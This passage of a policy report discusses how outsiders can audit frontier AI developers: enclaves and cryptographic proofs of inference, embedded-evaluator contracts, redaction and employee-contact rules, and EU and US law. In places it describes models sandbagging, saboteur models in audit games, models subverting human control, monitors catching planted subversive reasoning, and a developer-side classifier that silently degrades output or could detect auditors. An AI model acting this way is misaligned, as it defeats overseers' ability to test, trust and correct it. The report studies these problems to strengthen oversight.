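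A commitment to a model's weights identifies a file, but the auditor still needs evidence that this file produced the answers. Secure hardware can provide it. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or change. They can also sign a statement of which program the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit on this basis in *Attestable Audits*. The developer and the auditor each check the chip's signature to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program. The developer then sends the enclave its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to digests of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model, it also runs in an enclave, and they can check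 that the model's digest matches the one in the log.

The prototype used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantised to four bits. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model at higher precision on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype cost about 48 times as much. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost of running without the enclave.

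Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Cai and colleagues ran a similar model in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The enclave reduced output by less than 3% when the model handled 64 requests at a time. Speed may therefore not be the main obstacle, though Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span the multiple GPUs that large models require.

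An audit of a quantised model does not test the original, which the developer may deploy instead. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the more precise original. The enclave can prove that one is a quantised copy of the other, but not that they behave alike.

Everyone must also trust the company that made the hardware. Running the audit on several makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one chip could then leak the model. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance is probably that the hardware is hard to audit.

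### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show an auditor that a committed model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or requiring the auditor to rerun the model. The developer runs the model and commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. Each value must follow from earlier ones by a known equation. The proof system then uses random numbers that the developer can't control to combine these equations into a few checks, which almost certainly fail if any value is wrong.

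In 2024 the best system for proving language model inference could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026, and Solberg's *Sable* described a competing system the same month. According to Solberg, FlashProve can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for any one token.

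| System | What it checks | Largest model | Measured time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | A test score | 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A score on questions the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Sable (Solberg) | A complete reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
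| FlashProve (Anthropic) | One token, by default | 400 billion | 71–93 times the normal processing time |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Random parts of the calculation | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds |

The 0.6 billion is for a full set of checks. Song also tried parts of the method on larger models.

What a proof covers matters more to an auditor than the size of the model. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of words in a model's replies, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. Sable checks both the random choices and where the reply stops. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

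Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because proofs need exact arithmetic. Sable's version of one model gave the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. If customers get the original, the proof is about a different model from the one they use.

Song's system avoids this by checking the model as it normally runs, with an allowance for rounding. The checks are random, and at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply without being caught. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, and 6.6 times as much work.

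*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up more certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only a few that the checker picks at random. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the leading 2024 system. However, each check reveals some of the weights and provides less evidence about any single answer.

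An auditor can save money by asking for proofs of only a random sample. If the developer has committed to all 5,000 office transcripts, the auditor could ask for proofs of 299. At Sable's speed, proving 299 transcripts of 16,384 tokens each would take one GPU about 33 hours. That is affordable, but agents' transcripts can run to millions of tokens, far more than the longest text Solberg tested.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Their own "proof of training" therefore doesn't cover the training itself. It proves only how well the finished model answers the auditor's questions, so it can't show whether the developer trained the model to hide something.

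### Keeping the test secret as well

Most of these proofs protect the developer's secrets, but auditors also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that when an auditor tests a model through the developer's API, the developer can record every question and train later models on them. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep such data, but the customers can't verify this. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

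Bucknall and colleagues considered three ways to protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could hold the model and the test, but both sides would have to trust it, and developers would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day prove that the developer isn't recording the questions, though the researchers knew of no work on this. Secure hardware seemed promising, but an early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the auditor.

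Schnabl and colleagues' enclave improves on that demonstration by keeping both the weights and the test encrypted. In Liang and colleagues' system, by contrast, the developer sees the questions as soon as it makes its commitment, so the auditor can safely use them only once.

Secrecy has drawbacks for the auditor. The enclave releases a single overall score, but in Anthropic's audit game, an auditor with only the summary would have missed two of the three saboteurs. Letting the auditor read the transcripts would help, but might reveal more about the model than its developer will accept. Secrecy also prevents the developer from helping. After one early evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. The model may also still recognise that it is being tested, because the enclave hides the test only from the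 developer.

### What a perfect record can leave out

The tools are most promising for proving which model is running. A summary of FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because auditors or customers could check that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated.

The same weights can still behave differently in use. Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable that a classifier would watch for people using the model to develop advanced language models, and would silently make it perform worse for them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue for guarantees about the running system as well as its training. A digest of Fable's weights would be the same with or without the classifier. A developer could cheat by using a similar classifier to recognise auditors, so a commitment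 should also cover filters, hidden instructions and the rules for routing requests between models.

None of the tools shows that the developer logged everything. If the developer discards the bad runs before it commits, the remaining transcripts will all still match the root. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a similar gap in checks of computation. GPUs process many requests together, so a developer could add an unreported request to a batch and report only the others. This is easier to hide if auditors accept approximate matches because GPU results vary slightly. To find a missing run, an auditor needs a second record that the developer didn't prepare, such as the computing bills or the message board that METR used at OpenAI.

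A proof also doesn't show whether the test was worth running, and it may even help a developer that chooses a weak one. In the earlier example of a developer that designs its own test, half of the models the regulator approved were unsafe. The developer's strategy works only if the regulator believes that the developer ran the announced test and reported the true result, and a cryptographic proof gives the regulator good reason to believe both.

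## Documents: the access that contracts, standards and laws promise

Nearly every check described so far, from drawing transcripts at random to comparing them with computing bills, needs the developer's consent. The terms of access determine which checks an auditor can make. In autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, companies and auditors began to publish more of those terms. Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". An auditor who works inside a developer on such terms is called an embedded evaluator.

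### The agreements of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

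| Agreement | Subject | Access to evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | METR uses internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic has no veto but can redact within set categories |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR samples checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay |
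| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models work against human control | OpenAI provides selected models, checkpoints and training records | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce sees selected tests, a handful of models and many transcripts | Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
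| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire analyses the models' internals | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI's agreements offer less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the pledge companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that no standards for embedded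 evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has already agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### Who chooses the evidence

METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities, decide what to search for and run its own experiments within one training run. This matters because bad behaviour may appear only briefly. Suppose the run produced 200 checkpoints, and the model schemed openly in ten consecutive ones before further training hid the problem. A developer that picked 20 checkpoints for the auditor could avoid all ten. A random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 66% of the time, and an auditor who took every tenth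 checkpoint would always get one.

But METR can sample only from that run. Choosing the largest run is reasonable, since it is likely to produce the most capable model. If a smaller run produced a more dangerous model, though, even careful sampling from the largest run would not reveal it.

Apollo will receive "selected" models and checkpoints. If OpenAI selects them, Apollo will be in the same position as the auditor with 20 hand-picked checkpoints, except that it will also get records of how OpenAI intervened during training. Apollo may be able to use those records to work out which other checkpoints to ask for.

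Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In the economic models of disclosure, a developer could hide bad results because its audience didn't know whether it had any results. Publishing a refusal makes this much harder when the request names a particular record. OpenAI could still hide records that Transluce doesn't know about, so Transluce also needs a way to find out what records exist.

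An auditor with employee-like access can run the searches itself, so it knows which search terms produced the sample and can try others. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to rely on OpenAI's search, which missed most of the attack.

### What the auditor may publish

Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in October that Anthropic could veto METR's reviews under the older terms. Anthropic can now only redact material that falls into categories set in advance. But it also decides what falls into them, so how much the new terms limit Anthropic depends on how narrow the categories are and how fairly it interprets them.

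Redactions do less harm when the auditor has the right to describe them. METR was free to disclose whether its November findings depended significantly on redacted evidence, so readers know they can't check much of the argument. They still can't tell whether the missing evidence was stronger or weaker than the published evidence, and METR notes that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

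Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

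Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is useful, but it will not settle every case, because much unfavourable information about an unreleased model is also confidential. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the agreement.

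OpenAI may also ask auditors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September already included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the report then describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn that the developer's own checks had missed the problem.

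Transluce has accepted the most serious restriction. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such an internal model, so if Transluce found a similar danger in a similar model, it could not tell the public. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. This is valuable because the committee has authority over OpenAI, but the committee is also part of the organisation being examined.

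### Whether employees may speak freely

Employees often know about evidence that an auditor wouldn't think to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By Von Arx's reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors may really talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo can speak with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with people it has not yet approved.

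Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 people worked on a model and six of them know about a serious problem. An auditor who interviews 15 people at random has a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the six. If each of the six has a 20% chance of approaching the auditor privately, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. If they know that the auditor must tell the company, and this lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one will come forward falls to 26%.

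Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. A good argument for this is that an employee may be mistaken, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a conversation doesn't. OpenAI can refuse to attest to an embarrassing truth, but Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made these rules more contentious. OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

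The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, and reports being told that the problem was how it was done. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the investigation. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while telling an auditor something the auditor needed to know. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to auditors if they are unsure what the rules allow. The people on a list of approved contacts at least know they may speak, but other employees have no such assurance. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the November terms unacceptable.

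### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has organised its assessment of OpenAI around four claims, which it will test in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

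By "subversion", Apollo means attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control.

Missing evidence is easier to notice when an audit starts from stated claims. The first claim requires training data and records of how OpenAI changed the training, and the third requires records of internal use. If OpenAI supplies plenty of test results but few records of internal use, readers can see that Apollo has tested one claim better than the other. Without stated claims, Apollo might write a long report about the test results, and readers might not notice the gap. Apollo will also publish a list of the questions it could not assess.

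The first three claims are negative, which makes them hard to establish. Suppose OpenAI's staff had started ten million agent runs, and Apollo drew about 30,000 at random and found no subversion in them. Apollo could rule out a subversion rate above one in 10,000, but there could still have been up to 1,000 attempts. It would also have to search for suspicious runs. The fourth claim requires a different kind of test, such as planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many OpenAI's monitors catch.

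Researchers at Nightingale said the limits on Apollo's access could leave it unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo has the right to explain those limits, which would make such a failure visible. That would be better than a vague reassurance, but the public would have learned little about the models from four months of work.

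### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

In September, before OpenAI announced its agreements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
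- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with employees.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
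- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

None of these conditions explicitly requires the auditor to draw the sample, but the fifth would usually allow it, since a senior risk assessor can presumably look up transcripts without asking another department to choose them.

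METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. OpenAI's programme meets much of the second, because it involves four organisations with different specialities, but falls well short of the fifth. It is unclear how independent Goodfire is. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture may also fall short of the first condition, because it and Anthropic announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025.

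Several signatories work for organisations that want to do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in generous terms. They have limited power to insist on them. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted much narrower access at OpenAI. Transluce has promised to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the same forum, so that readers can see the difference.

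### Four levels of assurance

The letter lists conditions for a credible evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a completed audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor still takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time | That the company's information is largely accurate and complete |
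| 2 | Examines more of the organisation, with more internal information | That the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | Verifies the important facts independently over a long period | That no unusually determined deception has escaped the checks |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, to a standard suitable for an international treaty | That the verification methods themselves work |

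They recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, because auditors lacked the technical means and the organisations to carry them out. To reach those levels, an auditor would need to know that the company had listed all its models and important records, and that the model being examined was the one in use. The tools for proving a model's identity are still prototypes, and none can prove that a list is complete.

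METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looks like a level 2 audit, because METR interviewed staff and examined extensive internal data. Transluce's six-week pilot, which covered a selection of tests, seems closer to level 1. Neither is designed to catch a company that keeps a second set of records.

### What European law requires

Companies enter the contracts voluntarily and can decline to renew them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but it does not require developers to give a private auditor access.

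The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can include the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible, depending on the risk. It suggests that 20 working days may be enough time for most risks and methods, whereas Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

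The Code does not define exactly what access is appropriate in each case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make the term more precise in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Their taxonomy separates three things that a developer can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator with full access to the weights may still fail if nobody explains how the model works or if the test is due on Friday. They combine the first two into three access levels:

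- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

They suggest that these levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code, and recommend that evaluators, companies and policymakers use them to describe what an evaluator received. Most current reports say little about access, and this would fill one of their largest gaps. But the levels don't specify who chose the evidence, and an evaluator could have AL3 access to the wrong checkpoint.

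The European Commission has stronger powers than a private auditor. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". That covers a developer that is asked for all its transcripts and sends only those that show no problems. But the Commission still has to ask for the right records and find out that some are missing.

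### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

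The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published only its good test results might break this rule if the selection made a dangerous model look safe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, so the rule will deter little unless violations are likely to be discovered.

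California also regulates redactions in the documents it requires. A developer may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the original for five years. The law also protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not include outside evaluators among those recipients.

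New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law gives private auditors a right to enter AI companies.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals as they stood in early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies,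 and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

A developer could not end that kind of access by declining to renew a contract. The evaluators would also need the right to see complete records, because an official who works in the building but sees only what the company selects has the same problem as the inspector on the upper floor at Theranos.

### Objections to deep access

One objection is that every additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods is another target for spies and thieves. The companies' current terms address some of this risk. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI can screen the staff for security problems and conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues argue that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably reduce the risk. Banks, for example, have long accommodated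 resident examiners, and Anthropic compares METR's team to them. The power to screen evaluators needs some limit, since a company could use it to reject its critics.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the most informative evidence may also be the most useful to competitors. White's letter gives this as the reason for refusing the parliamentary committee. Anthropic answers that a trusted evaluator can examine what the public can't see, then share reasoned conclusions. This compromise is sensible for secrets such as the amount of computing power used in training, but it works less well when experts could reasonably interpret the hidden evidence in different ways, as METR said of much of the evidence at Anthropic. In such cases, a second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's judgment without revealing anything to the public.

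Deep access also takes a lot of skilled labour. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will use six people for four months, so one such assessment at each of five developers would take ten person-years. The developers can afford that, but few people have the necessary expertise, and evaluators who examine one company's training methods may have to wait before working for a rival. Random sampling can keep some of the reading manageable.

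The doubts about METR's independence also apply to the new contracts. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but hopes for a broader assessment in 2027. Random assignment and central payment worked in Gujarat, where the regulator could compel factories to take part. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

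### Turning access into evidence

Even an independent auditor with full access may not produce a useful result. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this objection. Access lets an auditor collect evidence, but that evidence supports a conclusion only if the auditor's method could have shown the conclusion to be wrong. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had the weights of all five models and still trusted the wrong one after 160 person-hours.

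Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, described some of the practical difficulties of evaluation at a conference in October. Evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Evaluators must also test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better software may outperform a stronger one.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the more basic worry that research on whether AI systems might escape human control has few of the clear claims and accepted methods that auditing usually requires. Companies seldom make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. They publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks outside auditors have a valuable role,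 but fears that people are talking of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She also argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

This is a strong reason not to treat an embedded evaluator's approval as a safety certificate, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators out now, because auditors can already check the answers to some important questions. They can find out whether a company's monitoring covers all its agents, whether it trained against a model's chain of thought, or whether a set of transcripts includes most of an incident. Where no accepted method exists, auditors can publish enough of their evidence and reasoning for other researchers to dispute their conclusions, if their contracts allow it.
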